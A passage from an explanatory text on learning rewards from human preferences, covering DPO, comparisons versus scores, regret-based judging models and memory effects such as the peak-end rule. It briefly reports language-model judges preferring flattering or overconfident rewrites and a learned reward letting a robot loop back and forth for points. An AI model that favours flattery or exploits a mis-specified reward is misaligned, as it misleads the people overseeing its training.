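For a real language model, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also works in the other direction and gives the reward that would make a given policy optimal:

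$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels out. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

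Training on this loss makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the original model, and the rejected one less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward is then $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.14$. This corresponds to a predicted chance of only 53% that the chosen response is preferred, so training will keep widening the difference. The loss gives the most weight to pairs in which the rejected response still has the higher implied reward. In experiments without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

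In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did as well or better at summarization and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO also avoids the risk of a badly trained reward model spoiling the policy.

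DPO still depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Most pairs of responses are judged only once, and for such a pair the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implied rewards widens, whatever the value of $\beta$. The policy can therefore drive the rejected response's probability toward zero, even though the judge's preference may have been slight.

Standard DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the arrangement that worked badly in Pong. This is less of a handicap for a language model, which starts out much closer to good behaviour than an untrained game player. To ensure the comparisons involve text the model might produce, Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote the responses or, if that model isn't available, first training on the preferred responses.

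### Human comparisons beside other kinds of feedback

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) still describes RLHF as a central part of training language models after pretraining, and pairwise comparison as the standard way to train a reward model. The paper is about how to ask for fewer comparisons, because human answers are slow and expensive to collect.

Developers also use language models, called AI judges, to compare responses in place of people. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in which people write criteria and a language model applies them to each pair of responses. The model's judgments go into the same loss as human ones. This is much cheaper per comparison, but the reward model learns people's preferences only through the written criteria and the AI judge's interpretation of them.

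Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can check whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the result can serve directly as the reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a measurable goal, such as reducing the time people wait for a lift. Human comparisons are more clearly useful when nobody can write a reliable check, such as a check of whether an explanation is clear or whether the tone of a reply suits the person who asked.

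## Are comparisons more reliable than scores?

A judge could give each video clip a mark out of ten instead of choosing between two clips. The learner would then have a number for every clip and wouldn't need the Bradley–Terry model to estimate one. The usual reason for asking for comparisons is that people find them easier and make them more consistently. But ease and consistency are separate matters, and how much information each answer provides is a third.

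### Cancelling out strict marking

A judge needs a scale to score a clip, and people use scales differently. Suppose a strict judge scores every clip two points too low and a lenient judge scores every clip one point too high. If the strict judge scores a clip worth 7 and the lenient judge scores a clip worth 5, the results are 5 and 6, and the worse clip gets the higher score. If the strict judge compares both clips herself, her strictness lowers both equally and doesn't affect her choice. The same is true of a judge who gets stricter during the day, provided she sees the two clips together.

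Comparing two options cancels only the errors that affect both equally. A judge who takes off two marks for a noisy motor will still be biased against a noisy run when comparing it with a quiet one.

Scores also can't rank the best items if all of them get the maximum mark, as *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) notes.

The idea of measuring quality by comparison goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who set it out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). One of Thurstone's examples was a person judging samples of handwriting. Each sample produces some impression of excellence in her, which may differ from one occasion to the next, and she picks the sample that makes the better impression at the time. In the simplest version of the model, known as Case V, the chance that she prefers sample 1 is

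$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the samples' true qualities, $\sigma$ is the size of the random variation in the difference, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the qualities differ by exactly $\sigma$, she picks the better sample 84% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with the logistic function in place of $\Phi$. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone recalls applying the law to the seriousness of criminal offences, for which there is no natural unit.

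The law explains how to get a scale from comparisons. Whether people compare better than they score is a question for experiments.

### Seven experiments with online workers

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the higher value. They then converted the numbers into comparisons. For example, if a worker guessed that one person in a photograph was 30 and the next was 40, they counted this as judging the second to be older.

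| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
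| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers made fewer errors on every task when they compared items than when they scored them. Workers' estimates of the distances between cities put pairs of distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, little better than chance. Workers who only had to say which distance was longer were wrong 17% of the time. If people compared things by first scoring each one, their scores would order things as accurately as their comparisons do, so Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way.

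The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for them the table shows how often workers disagreed with one another. These two tasks are the most like judging a robot's behaviour or a chatbot's reply, and the advantage of comparing was small on both.

The times are for the whole job, and workers who made comparisons gave fewer answers. Response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reanalyses the same data, imply that each worker on the tagline task made five comparisons or gave ten scores. A comparison therefore took about 50 seconds and a score about 34. For the city distances, the counts imply about 10 seconds for a comparison and 19 for an estimate. So comparing two items took less time than scoring both, but a single comparison wasn't always quicker than a single score. Ten scores also order all 45 possible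 pairs of taglines, while five comparisons order only five.

Every worker earned 20 cents, but those who gave scores did more work for it, which may have made them less careful.

Later studies with people leave the question open. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, found an advantage for comparisons over majority votes on labels, not over numerical scores. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, had people teach a real robot a movement by either giving single attempts star ratings or comparing two attempts. Each format used its own learning algorithm, so the robot's progress depended on the algorithm as well as the quality of the answers.

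### Accuracy from many answers

A score from 1 to 7 can give up to 2.8 bits of information, and one from 0 to 100 up to 6.7, compared with a single bit for a comparison, though random error uses up some of this. To find out which format gives better estimates overall, Shah and colleagues considered $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items. They calculated the average squared error per item in the worst case, using the best possible method of estimation:

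$$\text{Scores:}\quad \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

$$\text{Comparisons:}\quad \text{between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_o$ are the sizes of the random errors in scores and in comparisons, respectively. Both formulas shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so which format is better depends on how noisy each one is, not on the number of answers.

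The quantity $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, and it approaches zero when the items differ greatly compared with the noise. The judge then gives the same answer every time, and the learner cannot tell a large gap from a very large one. Even when $\kappa$ is 1/4, the formulas guarantee that comparisons are better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. Where the formulas don't guarantee that either format is better, Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few questions with known answers.

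They did this with three of their own tasks, repeatedly drawing five workers at random from each group and estimating the true values from their answers. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error for city distances (0.17 against 0.33) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). For spelling mistakes, the errors of the two formats were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35. Comparisons produced the more accurate ranking on all three tasks.

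The choice of pairs also matters. If judges compare items within two separate groups and only one pair links the groups, the learner has little evidence of how the groups compare with each other. This problem doesn't arise with scores, because each item is scored individually.

### Using scores from judges with different standards

Scores can still be useful when some judges are stricter than others. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2019) proved that some methods that use scores do better than any method that uses only rankings, even if every judge distorts her scores arbitrarily, as long as the scores preserve her own ranking.

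A small example shows how this is possible. Run A is better than run B. A strict judge would give them 3 and 2, and a lenient judge would give them 9 and 8. Each judge sees only one run, assigned at random. If the strict judge gets A, the scores are 3 for A and 8 for B, so B leads by 5. If the lenient judge gets A, the scores are 9 and 2, so A leads by 7. The misleading gap is smaller than the correct one, so it pays to trust large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the learner picks A with probability

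$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{A's score} - \text{B's score}}{20}$$

This comes to 0.25 in one case and 0.85 in the other, or 0.55 on average. With rankings, the learner could do no better than a coin toss, because neither judge has seen both runs.

The proof assumes that people's scores rank the items correctly, but in the crowd experiments they often didn't. In practice, therefore, choosing comparisons over scores means getting less information from each answer but fewer wrong answers.

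### Same comparisons, opposite policies

Comparisons also hide how much better one option is. Imagine that two judges watch a robot hand someone a bottle of water. If they gave marks out of ten, these would be:

| Handover | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 9 | 9 |
| Slow | 8 | 3 |
| Bottle dropped | 2 | 2 |

Both judges prefer smooth to slow and slow to dropped, so their comparisons are identical. Suppose the robot has two policies. One always hands the bottle over slowly. The other is smooth half the time and drops the bottle the other half, for an average score of 5.5. The first judge would prefer the slow policy, which scores 8, but the second would prefer the risky one, because that judge gives slow handovers only 3.

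The Bradley–Terry model can estimate such gaps from how often a judge changes her answer, but these judges never do. Scores would show the size of the gaps if the numbers meant what they appear to mean, but they may not, as with the −60 for a patient's death. Wirth and colleagues doubt that people can reliably convey the extra information in a rating.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

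Even if people answered each kind of question consistently, their answers to the two kinds could conflict. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

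In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the risky one. For 127 of the students, this happened every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students had chosen the risky bet, they asked a higher price for the safe one only 6% of the time.

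Careless mistakes would not go so heavily in one direction. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they described their preferences as equally strong whether or not their prices later contradicted them. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, after several chances to reconsider. They still put a higher price on the risky bet in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe one.

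Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the reversals occur because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the bet's other features. In the first experiment, this left the price of a risky bet $3.56 above its average value. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A further experiment with 49 pairs supports this account, since the size of the possible wins affected only people's prices and the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

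In the psychologists' earlier work, ratings of how attractive a bet was depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did. Prices are different from ratings, so the reversals between choices and prices don't show that ratings and comparisons conflict. They do show that the form of a question can push most people's answers in the same direction, which asking more people won't correct. They don't show whether the choice or the price is closer to what a person really wants.

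### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for conflicts between ratings and comparisons of a language model's responses. Human judges and GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of responses, which they could call equal.

The human ratings and comparisons conflicted on 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these conflicts were mild, with one format giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of all pairs). The two formats gave opposite winners in 14% of all pairs, which is a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. GPT-3.5's answers on 42,000 pairs were about as inconsistent overall.

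The difference in format may not explain all of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons, because people also disagree when they answer the same question. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 63% agreement, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Ratings and comparisons also agree 63% of the time when scored this way. Switching formats may therefore have changed the answers no more than asking a different person would have.

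The evaluation format still influenced which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the chosen responses against a reference model's. When they compared the responses directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

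In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence against comparisons, but all their judges were language models. They took the response that a judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts. The judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two again, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

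The researchers also gave the judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. When the judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs. They called a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons, although the instructions allowed ties. Comparing responses side by side removes the effect of a judge's strictness, but it also draws attention to differences that shouldn't matter.

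Part of the gap between 35% and 9% could reflect how coarse the scores are, since a judge who gave everything a 5 would never switch. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested responses that broke some of the instructions. When they rewrote these in a confident tone, comparisons became much worse at identifying the better response, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. This suggests the scoring judges really were harder to distract. The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models, so they don't show whether people would react the same way.

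Human evidence of this kind is expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checks whether model judges are consistent, including between their scores and their comparisons. It estimates that repeating these checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

### Asking for both

One compromise is to ask how much better the preferred option is, for example "slightly" or "much". The first judge of the water bottles would call a smooth handover slightly better than a slow one, and the second would call it much better, so the learner could tell the two judges apart. A judge's tendency to mark strictly would still cancel out. However, one judge may say "much" where another says "slightly" for the same difference. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study rated the strength of their choices on a four-point scale, and a strong preference did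 not indicate that their prices would agree with it.

Another possibility is to let people use whichever format suits the case. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, did this with a robot arm that really did hand over bottles of water. After each handover, the person either gave a score from 1 to 10 or said whether it was better than another one. The program looked for the rewards $R$ that minimise

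$$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \Phi\!\left(\frac{R_i - R_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_p}\right) + \frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_{\text{scores}} (\text{score}_k - R_k)^2 + \text{prior}$$

where $R_i$ belongs to the preferred handover in each comparison. The first term is Thurstone's model. The second keeps the rewards close to the scores, which fixes the overall level that comparisons leave open. The prior keeps the rewards of similar handovers similar. The program estimates the noise levels $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_r$ from the data, so if people's scores are erratic it gives them less weight.

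The researchers trained the robot from scratch five times. On average, the estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8 during a run. People mostly gave scores to handovers that were very good or very bad, such as when the robot failed to let go of the bottle. Kupcsik and colleagues think this is because people can confidently say when a handover feels human or plainly unnatural.

This work shows that a robot can learn from a mix of scores and comparisons. Wirth and colleagues also cite it as a sign that mixing the formats improves performance, but the experiments involved only a few people and no robot was trained on scores alone or comparisons alone, so they don't show that a robot learns better from both.

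## What do people judge when they compare two behaviours?

The workers in Shah and colleagues' experiments knew what they were comparing, such as two distances or two ages, but a judge who watches two clips of a robot has to decide for herself what makes one better. Most algorithms assume that she adds up the rewards for the steps in each clip and prefers the higher total, apart from some random error. If she judges by something else, even perfectly consistent answers can mislead the algorithm, because it fits step rewards whose sums reproduce her choices.

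### Equal sums, unequal clips

A robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start with the robot five steps from the goal. In one it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a judge who added up rewards would have no preference. Most people would probably choose the clip in which the robot moves toward the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) expect their readers to do the same in a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*.

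The sum of the rewards in a clip is its *partial return*, which leaves out everything that happens after the clip ends. Put into the Bradley–Terry model, it gives

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret* instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. When actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ has a regret of

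$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_n)\Big]$$

The bracket contains the reward collected during the clip plus the best return still available afterwards. In the example, $V^*(s_0)$ is −5. After two steps toward the goal, three remain, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, seven remain, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Lower regret is better, so the two terms change places in the formula:

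$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

This predicts that the judge will choose the first clip 98% of the time, while partial return predicts 50%.

Partial return can even favour the wrong clip. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Only the second contains a penalty, so partial return favours the first.

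### The delivery game

To see which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and both ended the run. A normal step cost $1 and a step on brick cost $2, while coins added $1 and roadblocks took away $1. The workers played practice rounds, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

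Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each formula predicted the answers. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Roughly, the partial return formula gave a typical answer a probability of 54%, and the regret formula gave it 57%. Regret therefore describes people's judgements slightly better, but neither formula predicts them well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since people make random errors and an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any formula.

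Stronger evidence comes from pairs with the same difference in partial return, where partial return cannot explain why preferences vary. Whether the difference was exactly 1 or exactly 2, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

The researchers also divided the answers into groups and learned a reward function from each group. With about 180 answers or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret formula did so more often. This comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the answers only to improve its results. Without those answers, the policies learned with partial return did worse than choosing moves at random.

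The regret model assumes that the judge can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in a task she doesn't know well. Regret is also harder to compute, because $V^*$ changes whenever the learner revises its estimate of the reward.

### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

Suppose people do judge by regret, but the algorithm assumes partial return. In a second paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what it learns. The *optimal advantage* of an action is

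$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Adding up the advantages in a clip and reversing the sign gives its regret. Both formulas therefore compare sums of step scores, and an algorithm that fits step scores to regret-based answers will learn advantages, even if its designers call them rewards.

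In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step. The learned score is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. Using these scores as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the highest possible total is 0 and the robot gets it only by taking a best action at every step. Learning is also faster, because each score immediately shows whether the step was good. In simulations, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned scores than with the true reward.

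Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why algorithms based on partial return do so well in practice, even though the partial return assumption describes people poorly. Their explanation fits the Enduro result, where people gave the agent credit for getting closer to other cars.

Small errors in the scores can cause problems because the comparisons can't rule out a constant added to every step. If the constant is 1.5, a step toward the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The robot then gains 1 point each time it steps back and forth, and with no discounting it will do so forever.

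One way to avoid this is to skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest score in each state, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which is highest. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared this method with using the scores as a reward. The results differed in only 75, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. Another remedy is to let clips continue past the end of a run, with the agent standing still for a reward of 0. This brought the best score in each state closer to zero, where it should be, but not all the way.

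In these simulations, a program generated the answers from regret, so the results show what would happen if people followed the formula exactly. Even exact advantages have a drawback, because they depend on the map as well as the goal. If a shortcut opens behind the robot, a reward of −1 per step will still lead it to the fastest route, but the learned advantages will keep penalising every step toward the shortcut.

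### What the judge expects to happen next

A judge can only go by what she believes will happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models the judge as adding the rewards in a clip to the value she expects from its last state. Suppose a robot heads for a closed bridge in one clip and takes a longer, open road in the other. A judge who doesn't know the bridge is closed prefers the first clip. Her goal is the right one, but a learner that treats her preference as a reward will teach the robot to approach the closed bridge. Asking more people won't help if they all believe the bridge is open.

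*SP3O* (2026) notes that most work still assumes people judge by partial return, and proposes a measure between partial return and regret. To use this measure, the judge only has to predict how the policy she is watching would continue, without knowing what the best policy would do.

Expectations also matter in conversations with chatbots. Developers usually treat the score of a response as the entire reward for that turn and ignore how the response affects later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this makes more sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage takes the future into account. For example, asking the user for a missing detail may be the best next step even though it gives them nothing yet. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people often favour unfinished reasoning if they expect it to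 turn out well.

Researchers can also choose pairs for which the two formulas give the same result. If nothing in the task is random and two trajectories have the same start and end states, the values of those states cancel out, and the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories for this reason, using a program as the judge. However, longer trajectories make credit assignment harder.

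### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one well. Judging a decision by how it happened to turn out is known as *outcome bias*. To keep luck out of the measure, the general definition of regret uses the expected result of each action instead of the actual one:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

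Knox and colleagues give an example with two choices. The safe one always returns 0, and the gamble has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a judge who compares outcomes prefers a winning gamble to the safe choice, and the safe choice to a losing gamble. If she never makes a mistake, the learner can't work out from her answers whether to gamble.

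A judge who evaluates the decision rather than its outcome answers differently in the two cases. When the prize is 9, she prefers the safe choice even to a gamble that won. When the prize is 11, she prefers the gamble even if it lost. Her answers therefore show which risks are worth taking. A ranking of outcomes could not show this in the example of death and a cure.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question. The delivery game had no chance events, so its data don't show which way people tend to judge.

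Showing the judge several runs of each policy is another way to reduce the effect of luck. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) recommends this and argues that comparing small batches should not be much harder than comparing single runs. But small batches usually miss rare disasters. If a treatment kills 1% of patients, a batch of five patients has a 5% chance of including a death.

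### Changing what people judge

Instead of looking for a formula that fits people, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the formula. They used the delivery game again and taught everyone its rewards first, then tried three kinds of change:

- They displayed the partial return or regret of each clip beside it, without telling people to use the number. This is possible only if the designers already know the reward.
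- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and to base their answers on it. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged a different one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judging by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

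| Change | Target | People per group | Did answers move toward the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on display | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers on display | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
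| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The results in the last column are less certain than those in the column before it, because the researchers judged them from graphs without a statistical test. In one row, the learned reward improved even though the answers had not moved toward the target.

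Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They reported more trouble concentrating than the group trained on partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret formula better than trained people's preferences fitted partial return.

A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that good decisions could end badly. With ten people per group, asking about better decision-making had no significant effect. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved people significantly toward judging the decision, so a question can influence judges in a direction its designers did not expect.

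When such a change works, it removes the mismatch between what people compare and what the algorithm assumes they compare, but it can introduce other errors. People who look only at immediate outcomes ignore where a clip is leading, and the researchers think the reward was worse after training on partial return because such answers lack information. People who judge decision-making rely on their beliefs about the best route, including mistaken beliefs about a closed bridge.

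The bias therefore partly moves instead of disappearing, though designers who have tested a question at least know something about its effect. Instructions are hard to keep neutral. Christiano and colleagues told their judges to choose the clip in which better things happened, which in effect asked about immediate outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting one set of answers about outcomes and another about decisions. The first could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second that buying a ticket was a poor decision.

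### The cold-water experiment

Memory may prevent a judge from taking the whole clip into account. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most found the last 30 seconds still painful, but distinctly less so. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

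Suppose that ten seconds at 14 °C score −8 and ten seconds of the warmer ending score −6. Adding up these rewards gives −48 for the short trial and −66 for the long one, which favours the short trial. But if people follow the *peak-end rule* and average the worst moment and the last, the short trial scores −8 and the long one −7, which favours the long trial. According to *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, other evidence suggests that duration plays only a small part when people look back on unpleasant experiences.

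The rule also has some support from research on people watching videos. *From Experience to Memory* describes an earlier experiment in which viewers used a slider to rate their feelings during short film clips without a plot. Their most extreme and final ratings best predicted how they rated the whole clip afterwards. However, the rule seems to hold less well when feelings are mild. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which people looked back on an ordinary day. The average of their feelings, weighted by duration, best predicted how they judged the day, and they largely ignored how it ended. Watching a van cross a grid probably produces mild feelings too, more like those of an ordinary day than those of holding a hand in cold water.

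Nobody seems to have tested the peak-end rule directly on comparisons of agents' behaviour. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) names it as a threat to the assumption that people judge a clip by adding up its steps. As a precaution, the researchers played both clips side by side in an endless loop, with no time limit. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) comes closer to applying the rule. It considers the hypothesis that, to people correcting a robot, the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then worsen until they step in. But deciding when to step in is a different task from choosing between two finished clips.

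When people favour clips that end well, they may be looking ahead from the last state, as the regret formula assumes, or simply remembering it best. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a direct test, which could use two clips with the same start, end and total reward but a different order of events. For example, the van might collect its coins early in one clip and late in the other. Partial return and regret would both predict a tie, while a judge who mainly remembers endings would prefer the second clip.

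Judges usually compare clips of equal length, so neglect of duration matters less here than in the cold-water experiment. Endings should also have little effect when clips last a second or two and the judge can replay them. The risk is greater with Akrour's robots, where the judge compares a whole new demonstration with one she remembers.

### Giving some moments more weight

In their 2012 paper on APRIL, Akrour and colleagues remarked that a judge might like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it. They suggested learning preferences about fragments, using methods that rank a collection by one of its members. Their own utility function could not rank a trajectory by a single fragment because it averaged over the whole trajectory.

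Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a neural network to work out which moments matter. It scores a clip as

$$U(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The score $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole clip, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a robot makes three good steps, each scoring 1, and then flips over, which scores −3. The unweighted sum is 0, the same as for a clip in which nothing happens. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weighted sum is −1.8, so the judge should prefer the uneventful clip.

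The researchers acted as judges themselves and answered 100 to 1,000 queries per task. The agents then learned from recorded behaviour. The table gives average scores over four tasks of each kind, with eight runs per task:

| Tasks | Plain sum | Plain sum, with memory of earlier steps | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a maze | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
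| Robot arm | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |

In example clips from the maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned toward the goal or flipped over, moments a person would plausibly notice. With 300 answers, the method also taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips. The robot didn't learn to do them when the reward depended only on the current state and action, because such a reward can't reflect how many times the robot has already rotated.

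It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights, because the model with memory in the table used a different kind of network. Preference Transformer also did well when the answers came from a program that adds up rewards, so its advantage can't come only from the way people weigh moments. Other results do support the view that people do more than add up rewards. On some tasks, the models based on plain sums did worse with human answers than with the program's, and people often disagreed with the program. In the maze, for example, the researchers noticed which way the robot was heading, which the program didn't take into account.

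Kim and colleagues train the agent using only $\hat r_t$ as the reward, leaving out the weights. If a high weight reflects a quirk of memory, leaving it out may remove some of the bias. But if the judge gave a moment more weight because it mattered, the agent loses that information. We can't tell which is the case from the comparisons alone.

Asking judges for their reasons might help. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people record why they preferred a clip, and the reward model learns from these reasons as well as from the choices. The model still combines separate scores for each step, but a reason such as "it came too close to the wall" would narrow down which steps decided the choice.

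## How consistent are human judgements?

Training on comparisons assumes that the answers are consistent enough for one set of scores to explain them. But a person can answer the same query differently on another day, their standards can shift over months, and someone else may want something different. Collecting more answers helps when the problem is carelessness, but not when people disagree about what is good.

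### Asking the same person twice

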